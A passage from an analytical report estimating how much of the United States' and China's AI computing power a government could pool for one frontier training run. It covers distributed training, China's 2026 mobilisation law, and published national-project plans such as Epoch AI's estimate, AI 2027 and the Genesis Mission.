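A frontier run that synchronised at every step would exceed the capacity of a network like CENI. Each 6-petabit link in Epoch AI's design would need 60,000 channels like the one that carried the telescope data. A trillion-parameter model that takes a step every ten seconds would still need 16.

With Decoupled DiLoCo, a low-communication training method, however, a single channel could provide nearly six times the capacity needed for the same model's updates. China's telecoms companies also have far more fibre between large cities than this research network uses.

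The missing fibre in the west is therefore a fairly small obstacle to a pool, because the remote, poorly connected centres it would exclude would add little computing. The eight hubs have better lines. China Mobile's Hubei branch, for example, reports a latency of 10 milliseconds between Wuhan and the hubs.

### Nvidia and Huawei chips

Some Chinese data centres use Nvidia chips with Nvidia's CUDA software, while others use Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei's CANN software. Tom's Hardware concludes that this makes it impossible to combine the data centres into one seamless cloud service. That conclusion is fair for a customer who wants to run the same program anywhere without changing it.

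With data parallelism, each site in a state training run can use code written for its own chips, so the run does not need seamless service. But combining Nvidia and Huawei chips would take more work than Google's mix of two TPU generations, because Nvidia's and Huawei's software have much less in common, and small numerical differences could build up during a long run. A developer would want to test the combination on smaller models for weeks first.

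Mixing chip types is harder inside a data centre than between data centres. Each copy of a large model needs thousands of matching chips with fast local connections. If a centre has 5,000 Nvidia chips in one hall and 5,000 Ascend chips of several generations in another, it may have to act as two or more separate sites, each with its own copy. Each extra copy somewhat reduces the quality of the trained model. The Strategist reports that incompatible chip designs and standards are common across the overbuilt data centres, which suggests many of these centres would be awkward to use.

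Beijing's industrial policy should make the mix of chips simpler over time. In November 2025 the government began paying up to half of the electricity bills of data centres that use Chinese chips, partly to offset the chips' higher power consumption. As Nvidia's share falls, more of a future pool would run on Huawei's software, although other Chinese chip makers have their own.

### What can trigger mobilisation

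China passed its first National Defense Mobilization Law in 2010. The legislature's Standing Committee adopted a revised version on 28 August 2026, with 14 chapters and 82 articles, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). It took effect on 1 October, so it is not yet clear how officials will use it.

People's Daily (人民日报) carries the official text of the mobilisation law in *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). Under Article 13, the Standing Committee can order general or partial mobilisation when China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or development interests come under threat, and the president then issues the order. Under Article 14, if the threat is direct and needs an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can take mobilisation measures themselves and inform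 the Standing Committee at the same time.

"Development interests" are new in this law. The 2010 version mentions only the other four (潮州市人民政府, *中华人民共和国国防动员法*). But development interests were already a ground for mobilisation in the more general defence law of 2020 (China Daily, *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense*, 2020), so the revision mostly brings the two laws into line.

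The phrase has no definition. Kwiatkowski argues in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia* that it could cover sanctions, export controls or pressure on shipping. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, also thinks that China could now invoke the law without being at war, according to the news site Domino Theory. On either reading, Chinese leaders could treat a rival's rush to build a more powerful AI model, or the collapse of an AI treaty, as sufficient grounds. Domino Theory notes that Chinese courts are not meaningfully independent of the Party, so a company could not expect a judge to suspend the order, as it might in the United States.

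The president has to issue a mobilisation order, so other governments would notice if Beijing used one in a breakout. If Beijing wanted to keep a training run secret, it would do better to instruct state-owned companies without invoking the law.

### Duties of telecoms and technology companies

The law's first 56 articles do not mention computing power or data centres, and neither do summaries of the final version's later articles. The complete April draft in NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026) does not mention them either. Officials would have to rely on broader terms.

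Article 8 commits the state to using advanced technology in mobilisation and to developing mobilisation forces in "emerging fields". In an interview by 佟 (2026), *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*, Xu Kui of the National Defence University listed the oceans, space, cyberspace, biology and AI as the main emerging fields. Li Weihai, who heads a school of national security in Beijing, said the new provisions extend mobilisation to data support, the scheduling of computing power and the protection of networks. The interview appeared in the military press, so their interpretation probably reflects official thinking, but it is not part of the law.

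Telecoms and cybersecurity companies have more specific duties. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) explains that Article 60 lists them among the industries that must perform national defence service once mobilisation begins, and must prepare and train for it in peacetime. Cloud companies and AI developers are not on the list, but it still covers China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, telecoms companies that also run large data centres and own much of the long-distance fibre.

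The April draft defines national defence service as supporting military operations, dealing with the effects of war and helping to keep order. A training run would fit only if the army presented the model as support for its operations, which would not be hard for a frontier model with obvious military uses.

Article 49 works much like an American priority order. After mobilisation, any company that supplies energy, equipment, technology, data or software for military research and production must serve that work first. If the army commissioned a model from an AI developer, the developer's chip suppliers and cloud providers would probably have to put the job ahead of their other customers. The law defines military products as equipment, materials, devices and similar items for military purposes, and a trained model fits that list awkwardly. Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National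 Mobilization* nevertheless describes models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as assets that the state could mobilise.

The government could also control the supplies a data centre depends on. The draft's chapter on special measures allows controls on telecoms, information networks and energy once mobilisation begins. Officials could use these controls to reserve fibre between the sites or to direct electricity to a training cluster during a shortage. Datenna reports that the final version requires such measures to be necessary, reasonable and timely.

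### The data system

Article 7 creates a system for collecting and using data "closely related" to mobilisation. Datenna, which sells intelligence on Chinese companies, concludes that the army now faces no legal barrier to obtaining a Chinese company's data. But the article is a single sentence, and it requires officials to collect the data lawfully and keep it secure, so its effect will depend largely on more detailed rules.

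Article 26 may be more useful for pooling chips. It makes regular, constantly updated surveys of the country's mobilisation resources part of official statistics. Companies that receive a survey must answer truthfully, completely and on time. Once mobilisation begins, mobilisation offices may collect information directly if they can't get it through the usual channels. Under the April draft, a company that refuses or gives false answers would be ordered to correct this, then compelled to do so and possibly fined.

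Earlier surveys were unreliable. Thorne (2024), in *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, told a commission of the US Congress that poor data on available resources had long weakened the mobilisation system, and that reforms in 2018 and 2021 had reportedly been moderately successful. For AI chips, officials can check companies' answers against the monitoring platform in Shenzhen, which tracks the load on most of the country's computing capacity. Its records are harder to falsify than a survey form, but they may miss chips in private clusters.

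### Taking over a data centre

The law's strongest powers are in Chapter 10. In the 2010 law, the chapter's title referred to requisition and compensation. The final 2026 version adds expropriation, which was not in the April draft. Requisition gives the state temporary use of property, while expropriation lets it keep what it takes.

The draft lets a government at county level or above requisition "civilian resources" once mobilisation has begun, if government reserves cannot meet the need in time. These resources are facilities, equipment, premises and other goods that people or organisations use for production, services or daily life. Data centres and chips clearly qualify. Personal necessities, homes, nurseries, care homes and similar institutions are exempt, along with anything that other laws exempt.

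Only the army, the armed police or the militia can request a requisition. The civilian government then organises it, registers the property and gives the owner a receipt. A civilian laboratory could not request chips under this procedure by itself, so the military would have to sponsor the training run. Thorne describes the same division of labour under the 2010 law and says the army could requisition almost any public or private property with the government's approval.

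Owners must accept a requisition, but they get the property back after use. The state owes "fair and reasonable" compensation for damage and direct economic loss. This is narrower than compensation in the United States, where a laundry once recovered the value of customers it had lost. Kwiatkowski points out that the 2010 law made the state pay for converting civilian property to military use, and that the new version omits this provision. The law also makes no exception for foreign companies, so a foreign firm's chips in China could be requisitioned just as a Chinese firm's could.

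With these powers, China could take a whole data-centre campus, including the buildings and network equipment, within days of an order. To use such a campus, an American president would have to either leave the owner in charge under a priority order or get a new law from Congress.

### Drafting the engineers

China's law also covers the people who operate the chips. Under the April draft, men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 must perform national defence service when called, with exceptions for illness, pregnancy, school teaching and some other circumstances. The age limits don't apply to specialists needed for a particular task. Those called up keep their ordinary pay. The authorities can compel anyone who refuses, whereas an American government could not stop a key researcher from resigning.

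Compulsion may be less effective than it looks, because a frontier training run depends on engineers' judgement, which is hard to compel. An engineer who notices a subtle fault in the training data can report it or keep quiet. The army's attempts to use civilian experts have had mixed results so far. It has set up "new-type" militia units with specialists in AI, robotics and cybersecurity, but Thorne found that the units' training had long been poor, partly because military duties conflict with the needs of the specialists' employers.

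### Law on paper and mobilisation in practice

Thorne lists other weaknesses in the mobilisation system: unclear chains of command, too few staff, and civilian officials who neglected the work because they cared more about economic growth. The new law addresses some of these by giving the central Party leadership clear control, setting up a system for testing readiness, and formalising a reorganisation that began in 2019. Thorne judged in 2024 that Chinese leaders had moderate and growing confidence in the system.

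China controls about 70 per cent of the world's drone production, a dominance it lacks in AI chips. Yet researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that the drone industry could meet only 60 per cent of the country's wartime needs, mostly because civilian firms are hard to mobilise, Domino Theory reports. A defence think tank in Beijing wrote that resources the state cannot quickly identify and organise are "just potential resources and not actual defense capabilities". Likewise, a national chip total counts potential resources, which the state may not be able to organise quickly.

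AI chips may be easier to mobilise than drones. A drone maker has to change its products, supply chain and workforce for military use, while a data centre that already trains models can start a different training job on the same machines. The state would also have far fewer owners to deal with. The hard part is making the sites work together, which a legal order does not speed up.

Rivalry between provinces would probably cause less trouble in an emergency than it does now. A province that paid for a data centre wants local companies to use it and wants a share of any income from outside customers. An order from Beijing would override both demands. But the rivalry has already shaped what the provinces built, and no order can quickly turn dozens of half-empty centres with different chips into a few large clusters.

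A realistic Chinese pool would therefore start with the ten main clusters in the eight hubs. If the hubs hold 80 per cent of 1.9 million H100-equivalents, and nearly all of that is in the clusters, the clusters have about 1.5 million, or an average of 150,000 each. Each cluster could act as one learner in a Decoupled DiLoCo run. On Epoch AI's reading of the evidence, ten learners need nearly 1.6 times as much computing as one, so the pool would do the work of about 1 million H100-equivalents in one place, or 1.5 million if splitting the run carried no penalty. By comparison, Colossus 2 has 1.1 million H100-equivalents on a single campus.

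These figures assume that the government takes every chip in the ten clusters, that the chips in each cluster can work together, and that Nvidia and Huawei sites can share a run without further losses. Some chips will not meet these conditions, so the true figure is probably lower. Pooling would still help China more than the United States, because China's sites are much smaller. Even 1 million H100-equivalents would be five times what Qingyang expects to have at the end of 2026, while joining the five largest American campuses at a similar penalty would give about three times the capacity of Colossus 2.

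## Published plans for a single national AI project

As far as the public record shows, no government has yet pooled its country's AI chips for one frontier training run. Since November 2025 the United States has had a smaller programme that combines public and private computers for scientific research. Several writers have described how a government might pool chips for a frontier run. In their accounts, the state mostly buys new chips, or works through a leading company whose rivals agree to give up theirs. None of these accounts explains how engineers would train one model across the rivals' existing campuses.

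### Epoch AI's Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how large a training run such a project could carry out by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would pool private companies' chips and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. That share was 0.4 per cent for the Manhattan Project, equivalent to about 122 billion dollars a year today, and 0.8 per cent for Apollo, or 244 billion.

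For the larger budget, the calculation has two steps:

hardware speed = 0.8 × 244 billion dollars × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar

run size = hardware speed × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2

The 0.8 is the share of the budget spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, assuming a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing each year. The last figure in the first line is the H100's 16-bit speed per dollar, which implies a price of about $45,000 per chip. The result is 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second, or about 17 million H100s. In the second line, 0.4 is utilisation and 2 is the gain from using 8-bit numbers.

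The larger budget would give 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, about 6,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Berg and Ho round this up to 10,000 times. A budget the size of the Manhattan Project's would give half as much. At 30 per cent utilisation, which Epoch AI assumes elsewhere, the larger budget would give 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Berg and Ho also made a second estimate that does not depend on a state budget. They extrapolated from Nvidia's sales to American buyers that the United States would have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. They say a project using all of these could perform 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. With the utilisation and 8-bit speed from their first calculation, the total is 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹.

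The first route is to buy new chips, and the second is to take over chips that companies would have bought anyway. The totals are similar because, as Berg and Ho point out, companies were already on course to spend about as much on Nvidia's hardware as an Apollo-sized project would.

The estimate is weaker on electricity. Berg and Ho put all the chips on one site, as a worst case, and conclude that they would need 7.4 gigawatts. But 27 million H100s in ordinary servers would draw about 38 gigawatts with cooling. Berg and Ho get the lower figure by assuming that newer chips use roughly half as much power for the same work, which is reasonable, and then multiplying by 40 per cent utilisation. The multiplication looks like a mistake, because a chip running at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed still draws most of its power. If the site drew 60 to 80 per cent of its maximum, as AI data centres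 do on average, it would need 11 to 15 gigawatts, which is more than the 8.8 gigawatts of newly planned gas power that Berg and Ho rely on for 2027. The government would probably have to spread the run over several sites, and would then need the networks and training methods that the estimate leaves out.

Berg and Ho also suggest that the government could requisition electricity from nearby power plants under the Defense Production Act. The Act's authority to requisition lapsed in 1953, though a priority order for gas turbines would have a solid legal basis.

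### What companies are already spending

Private spending has since overtaken the budget in the estimate. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined 2026 capital spending forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at 720 to 740 billion dollars. That is three times the Apollo-sized budget and six times the Manhattan-sized one. The four companies spent over 210 billion dollars in the third quarter. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, rank the build-out among the largest peacetime industrial mobilisations in history.

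Some of this money goes on buildings, ordinary servers and projects abroad. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected AI servers to account for between 48 and 70 per cent of each company's capital spending in 2025. If those shares held in 2026, the four companies would spend about 415 billion dollars on AI servers. Berg and Ho's larger budget leaves 195 billion dollars a year for hardware, less than half as much.

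If a state added 195 billion dollars a year to this market, chip production would not rise to match, at least not quickly. Dean expected advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and memory manufacturing to limit output. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by 5 billion dollars because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. With supply this tight, a large new buyer would mostly push up prices or take chips that other American companies had planned to buy. Berg and Ho mention the price effect but do not include it in their figures.

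For their second route, Berg and Ho expected the United States to have 27 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. If sales grew on trend, it already had about 30 million in autumn 2026, about a year early. A national project in 2026 could therefore contribute mainly by consolidating existing chips. Berg and Ho estimate in a footnote that consolidation alone would give a project four to five times the computing power of the largest private effort and bring progress forward by about a year.

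Berg and Ho expected the full project to be about two years ahead of schedule, an estimate that now looks too high. If frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a private company will complete a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the end of 2027 and one of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year later. The project would then be one year ahead, provided that setting it up caused no delay. Berg and Ho warn that there might well be a delay, because developers need experiments and trial runs before a big jump in scale. They add that a war over Taiwan could prompt such a project but might also cut off its supply of chips.

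### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month forecast, written as a story, of how superhuman AI might arrive. It is based on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider the forecast much less certain after 2026. They explained in a November 2025 note that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The scenario is useful here because it describes possible ways to gather chips, but it is not evidence that they would work.

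In the story told in *AI 2027*, the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, has about 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power by August 2027. All American companies together have 70 per cent, and China has 10. Early that year the president considers nationalising OpenBrain, but advisers from the technology industry say this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". By August the White House has a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act to take trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share to 50 per cent. *AI 2027* acknowledges in a footnote that this would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted.

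In one of the story's two endings, the president carries out a gentler version of the plan. The government uses the Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five leading rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders agree not to sue and accept nominal payments, and in return they and much of their staff join the merged company. The Act no longer lets a president take a data centre from its owner, so the legal basis for the transfer is mostly the rivals' consent.

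OpenBrain ends up with 50 of the country's 70 percentage points of the world's AI computing power, or about 71 per cent of the national total. *AI 2027* says the other 20 points are in small clusters, in critical use, or too hard to collect and secure. The 71 per cent is a judgement unsupported by any calculation, but it roughly fits Dean's forecast, a supplement to the scenario. He expects that by the end of 2027 Google's AI developers will use 16 per cent of the world's AI computing power, xAI 12 per cent and Meta's AI developers 6 per cent. Together with OpenBrain's 20 per cent, that makes 54 per cent. The scenario's total could therefore come from a few large companies, without involving small owners.

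The merged company would not use all these chips for one training run. In Dean's breakdown for late 2027, the leading company uses 35 per cent of its computing for experiments, 22 per cent for generating training data and 20 per cent for training. Nearly all of that training is reinforcement learning or other work on an existing model. Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess. Experiments and data generation can run on separate campuses with little communication between them, so OpenBrain could use its rivals' chips almost at once. If the breakdown is right, a government could get much of the benefit of consolidation without having to synchronise distant sites.

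His largest pre-training run is also small compared with the national total. It lasts from April 2026 to March 2027 and uses 36 per cent of the leading company's chips, when that company has 14 per cent of the world's AI chips. The run therefore uses 5 per cent of all AI chips, or about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, and takes 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

In the story, China's government begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and merge the country's best researchers into a group led by a company called DeepCent. It sends over 80 per cent of new chips to one site next to the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By August 2027 the site has 5 million H100-equivalents, or 60 per cent of China's AI computing power. DeepCent uses another 15 per cent elsewhere.

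Sending new chips to one site is slower than connecting old campuses, but it needs no long-distance network. Dean expects the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25-fold a year. If a country's stock grows at that pace, the chips it adds in one year make up 56 per cent of its year-end total. If the government sent four fifths of those chips to one site, it would have 44 per cent of the national total there within 12 months, without moving any old chips. It would still need to have the buildings and power ready in time.

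In reality, China had done nothing comparable by December 2026, and its AI chips were still spread over many clusters. Dean's forecasts of chip supply have been more accurate. He expected 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026, and sales on trend would have reached about 42 million by September. He forecast that the leading company would have 1.6 million in late 2025, or 9 per cent of a total of 18 million, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million that December. His accuracy on production is only weak evidence that governments will act as they do in the story.

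### Aschenbrenner's "The Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that the American government would take charge of frontier AI by 2027 or 2028. In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be too powerful a weapon for any government to leave to a start-up. He thinks private companies can't protect their models from Chinese spies without help from the intelligence services. He also thinks that elected governments should command such a weapon, and that competition would push companies to neglect safety. He expects officials to be slow to see all this and then to act very fast, as they did in March 2020, when Congress approved spending worth over 10 per cent of GDP weeks after ignoring the coronavirus.

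Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture of cloud companies, AI developers and the government, perhaps through defence contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He does not expect soldiers to occupy data centres. The developers would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He writes that the West should "use every GPU we can find", but he does not work out the practical arrangements. Most of the computing power in his plan would come from a new trillion-dollar cluster.

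In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, Tabarrok (2024) accepts Aschenbrenner's main premises about the growth and military importance of AI but denies that a state takeover follows. Electricity and computing also transformed warfare without a Manhattan Project, because armies bought what they needed from private industry.

One weakness of the comparison with electricity is that frontier AI may have a bottleneck that a state could control, namely its largest clusters, which only a few companies can afford. Electricity had no such bottleneck, but the atomic bomb did, because it required enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a huge and conspicuous industry could make. Still, being able to control AI this way isn't a reason to merge the companies' chips. Officials worried about theft or safety could post guards and inspectors at each company instead. Aschenbrenner's argument for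 state involvement is therefore much stronger than his argument for a single project.

Events up to December 2026 are consistent with state involvement without a merger. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the United States as moving towards "soft nationalization". In June, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access. Senior officials had also reportedly discussed taking equity stakes in the big AI companies, and Sam Altman raised the idea of OpenAI giving the government shares. A stake in OpenAI would bring the government few chips, because OpenAI rents nearly all the chips it uses.

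### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to a real national project is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and describes it as combining the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI in "a single integrated system". Its goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

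Companies contribute by agreement. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that eleven partners pledged AI tools and computing credits worth 2.4 billion dollars in October 2026. Nvidia promised 1 billion dollars, AMD 500 million and OpenAI 200 million, and Anthropic and Google also took part. If the whole sum were computing time at 2025 rental prices, it would pay for about 750,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, or two thirds of Colossus 2's capacity. The real amount must be smaller because part of the pledge is software. By comparison, the four largest spenders put about 2.3 billion dollars a day into capital projects in the third quarter.

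The programme also divides its resources among many users. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. Split equally, the pledge would give each project about 2,500 H100-equivalents for 100 days, which is plenty for a scientific model but far too little for a frontier one. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, puts the mission's funding at 5 billion dollars, about 2 per cent of the Apollo-sized budget for one year. Genesis gives the government experience of sharing computers with companies, but not of training a single model on the companies' chips.

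### Partnership or compulsion

| Account | Where the chips come from | How the state gets them | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho (estimate) | new purchases, or all American chips | a budget of up to 244 billion dollars a year | 17 to 27 million H100-equivalents |
| *AI 2027*, United States (scenario) | five rivals of the leading company | the Defense Production Act, with the owners' consent | from 20 to 50 per cent of the world total |
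| *AI 2027*, China (scenario) | mostly new chips, sent to one site | gradual nationalisation | 75 per cent of the national total |
| Aschenbrenner (prediction) | a new cluster and the merged companies' chips | a joint venture with money from Congress | a trillion-dollar cluster |
| Genesis Mission (real) | national laboratories and company donations | voluntary agreements | 2.4 billion dollars in pledges |

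All three American plans in the table rely on the companies' cooperation or leave the question open. One reason to seek cooperation is that a government that seized the chips would still need the people who run them. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* stresses tacit knowledge, which staff have learned by doing and never written down. In *AI 2027*, the White House drops a plan to replace OpenBrain's chief executive after the employees protest. Cooperation also avoids lawsuits. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that he and his co-authors don't expect governments to nationalise the companies fully.

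A company that thinks it can win the AI race has little reason to give its chips to a competitor, because market rent would not compensate it for falling behind. Each owner would also gain by signing last, because the project would then need its chips most and the owner could set the price. *AI 2027* avoids this problem by having the rivals forgo "astronomically high payments" in exchange for a share of control. Real companies might refuse such a deal, particularly if they distrusted the company leading the project. A compulsory order would remove the last owner's bargaining power and could set the price at market rent.

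AI companies sometimes hand over chips to rivals for money, as SpaceXAI did to Anthropic, so a government with a large budget could probably get a campus or two by contract. That deal doesn't show that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all stop their own frontier work at the same time. To get most of the leading companies' chips within months, a government would probably need to offer them a role in the project and threaten to issue orders if they refused. Such a threat can fail, as Hegseth's did with Anthropic.

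## How much of a national chip total could serve one run

In late 2026 the American government could probably use between 4 and 22 per cent of the country's AI computing power for one training run. China could use a larger share, perhaps 8 to 58 per cent, but its total is at most a twelfth of America's. No government has tried this, so these estimates combine evidence from cases that each cover only part of the problem.

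### The cases side by side

| Case | Owners | Sites | Chips | Network | Largest model | Legal basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first Gemini models | 1 | several | TPU | Google's own | size unpublished | own property | shown, distances unknown |
| Meta since Llama 4 | 1 | several buildings | Nvidia | own fibre, under about 17 km | size unpublished | own property | shown with 100,000 chips |
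| Nvidia's Chicago–Ashburn test | 1 | 2 | Nvidia | fibre, 1,000 km | 340 billion parameters | contract | shown with 3,072 chips |
| Microsoft's Fairwater | 1 | 2 | Nvidia | dedicated fibre, 1,100 km | none named | own property | claimed |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 1 | 4 regions | TPU | 2–5 gigabits/s | 12 billion | own property | shown, million-chip results simulated |
| INTELLECT-1 | 30 | up to 14 at once | Nvidia | internet | 10 billion | volunteers | shown |
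| Covenant-72B | 70 or more | up to 20 at once | Nvidia | internet | 72 billion | paid volunteers | shown |
| China's CENI network | unpublished | unpublished | unpublished | reserved optical channels | 100-billion class | state research | claimed |
| Epoch AI's 23-site design | 1 | 23 | Nvidia | 6 petabits/s | 72 trillion | not considered | calculated |
| Pool of the five largest US sites | 5 | 5 | 3 makes | not built | none | Defense Production Act | untried |
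| Pool of China's hubs | many | 10 clusters | Nvidia, Huawei, others | partly built | none | mobilisation law | untried |

The Genesis Mission is missing from the table because it divides its computers among hundreds of separate projects.

In every run that worked, one organiser chose the software and all the chips came from one maker. When the chips had several owners, those owners had volunteered. The runs differ most in chip count and distance. Meta used 100,000 chips in neighbouring buildings, Nvidia used 3,072 across 1,000 km, and INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 across three continents. The longer-distance runs used fewer chips, but this doesn't prove that large runs fail over long distances, because companies with giant campuses have had little need to join distant ones, and volunteers don't own campuses of that size.

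No training run so far has combined rival owners, large campuses and several makes of chip, as a state pool would. The boldest claims about distance are the least detailed. For example, Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* concludes that the Chinese design appears to work, but the 98 per cent efficiency figure comes from the network's own director, who did not name a model.

### An estimate for the United States

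The estimate multiplies five numbers:

effective chips = national total × share at large sites × share compatible × share freed × efficiency kept

| Factor | Low case | High case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips in the country (H100-equivalents) | 30 million | 30 million | inferred from sales |
| Share at large sites | 15% | 27% | measured, roughly |
| Share of those with compatible chips | 66% | 100% | low measured, high assumed |
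| Share freed from present work | 50% | 90% | low inferred, high assumed |
| Efficiency kept after spreading the run | 80% | 90% | low inferred, high assumed |
| **Effective H100-equivalents** | **1.2 million** | **6.6 million** | |

The total of 30 million is the number of chips sold up to September 2026. If new chips take six months to enter service, only about 24 million are running in December. This hardly affects the result, because analysts count the chips at large sites from satellite images and permits, not from sales. The same five sites would hold 18 per cent of the smaller total instead of 15 per cent of the larger one.

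Those five sites are the low case. The high case adds 13 American sites with at least 200,000 H100-equivalents each. Most come from Epoch AI's June 2026 list, which includes some projections for later in the year. Amazon's site in Madison has about 510,000, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has about 450,000, and the smallest are two Meta sites with 200,000 each. Together, the 18 sites have about 8 million. The high case leaves out smaller sites because each would need its own legal order, network link and engineers but would add little computing power.

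The list may be missing a few large sites. Epoch AI has since expanded its coverage to 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If the United States had 44 per cent of its chips at sites worth pooling, the high case would rise to nearly 11 million. The other chips are spread across places like the data centres of small cloud companies, of which Epoch AI says there are at least dozens.

Nvidia chips provide 66 per cent of the capacity at the five largest sites, and the low case uses only those chips. The high case assumes that engineers can train one model on a mix of Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, which no public run has done.

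The low case assumes that every site could free half its chips from present work, because OpenAI used about half of its computing for research in 2025. The high case frees nine-tenths and leaves the rest for essential services and spares. Customers would notice the lost capacity in either case. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

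Epoch AI's reading of the DiLoCo evidence implies the low efficiency figure for three sites. The high figure depends on the penalty shrinking as models grow, and on engineers joining neighbouring campuses with fast fibre so that they count as one site. If neither happens, 18 separate sites would be only 57 per cent efficient, and the high case would fall to about 4 million.

Hardware failures needn't add a further loss. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* gives a rule of thumb, based on its simulations, that a run split among M learners loses about as much time to failures as a single group with 1/M as many chips. The high case would use about 3 million physical chips. If they were split among 18 learners, the run would lose about as much time to failures as one group of 160,000 chips. Colossus 2 alone has more than twice that many.

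| | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, every chip | 1.1 million | 2.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Low case | 1.2 million | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Ordinary frontier run, December 2026 | 1.9 million | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| High case | 6.6 million | 1.7 × 10²⁸ |
| OpenAI's whole fleet, end of 2026 | 7 million | 1.8 × 10²⁸ |

All rows assume 16-bit speed and 30 per cent utilisation, and 8-bit training could nearly double the figures. The frontier run figure extrapolates from Grok 4 using the trend of fivefold growth a year. The OpenAI figure assumes that its fleet grows fourfold in 2026, which Epoch AI thinks likely, and ignores any loss from spreading a run over OpenAI's many sites.

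In the low case, pooling isn't worthwhile, because a government that took half of three campuses would get hardly more computing power than it would from all of Colossus 2, and would have to deal with three owners instead of one. In the high case, it would have six times the computing power of Colossus 2, enough for more than three ordinary frontier runs. That is slightly less than OpenAI's whole fleet, although OpenAI couldn't put that fleet into one run without shutting down ChatGPT. Epoch AI projected in November 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

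Location limits an American pool most, because at least 73 per cent of the chips are outside the large sites. The number of sites and the share of chips freed from other work each change the result by a factor of 1.8 between the two cases. The efficiency of long-distance training, which has received most of the research attention, changes it by a factor of 1.1, or about 1.6 on the pessimistic reading for 18 sites. A government that wanted a bigger run would gain more from persuading or compelling owners to contribute chips than from improving training methods.

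### The same sum for China

| Factor | Low case | High case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips in the country (H100-equivalents) | 1.9 million | 2.5 million | inferred |
| Share at large sites | 40% | 80% | low assumed, high inferred |
| Share of those with compatible chips | 50% | 90% | assumed |
| Share freed from present work | 60% | 90% | assumed |
| Efficiency kept after spreading the run | 64% | 90% | low inferred, high assumed |
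| **Effective H100-equivalents** | **0.15 million** | **1.5 million** | |

These would perform about 4 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. The low figure is slightly below the compute used to train Grok 4, and the high one is somewhat below that of an ordinary frontier run in December 2026.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a larger total of 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. But that total includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Beijing can't requisition. The government also may not know about all the chips it could take, because owners of smuggled chips have a reason to keep them out of official surveys. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and possibly as many as 1.6 million.

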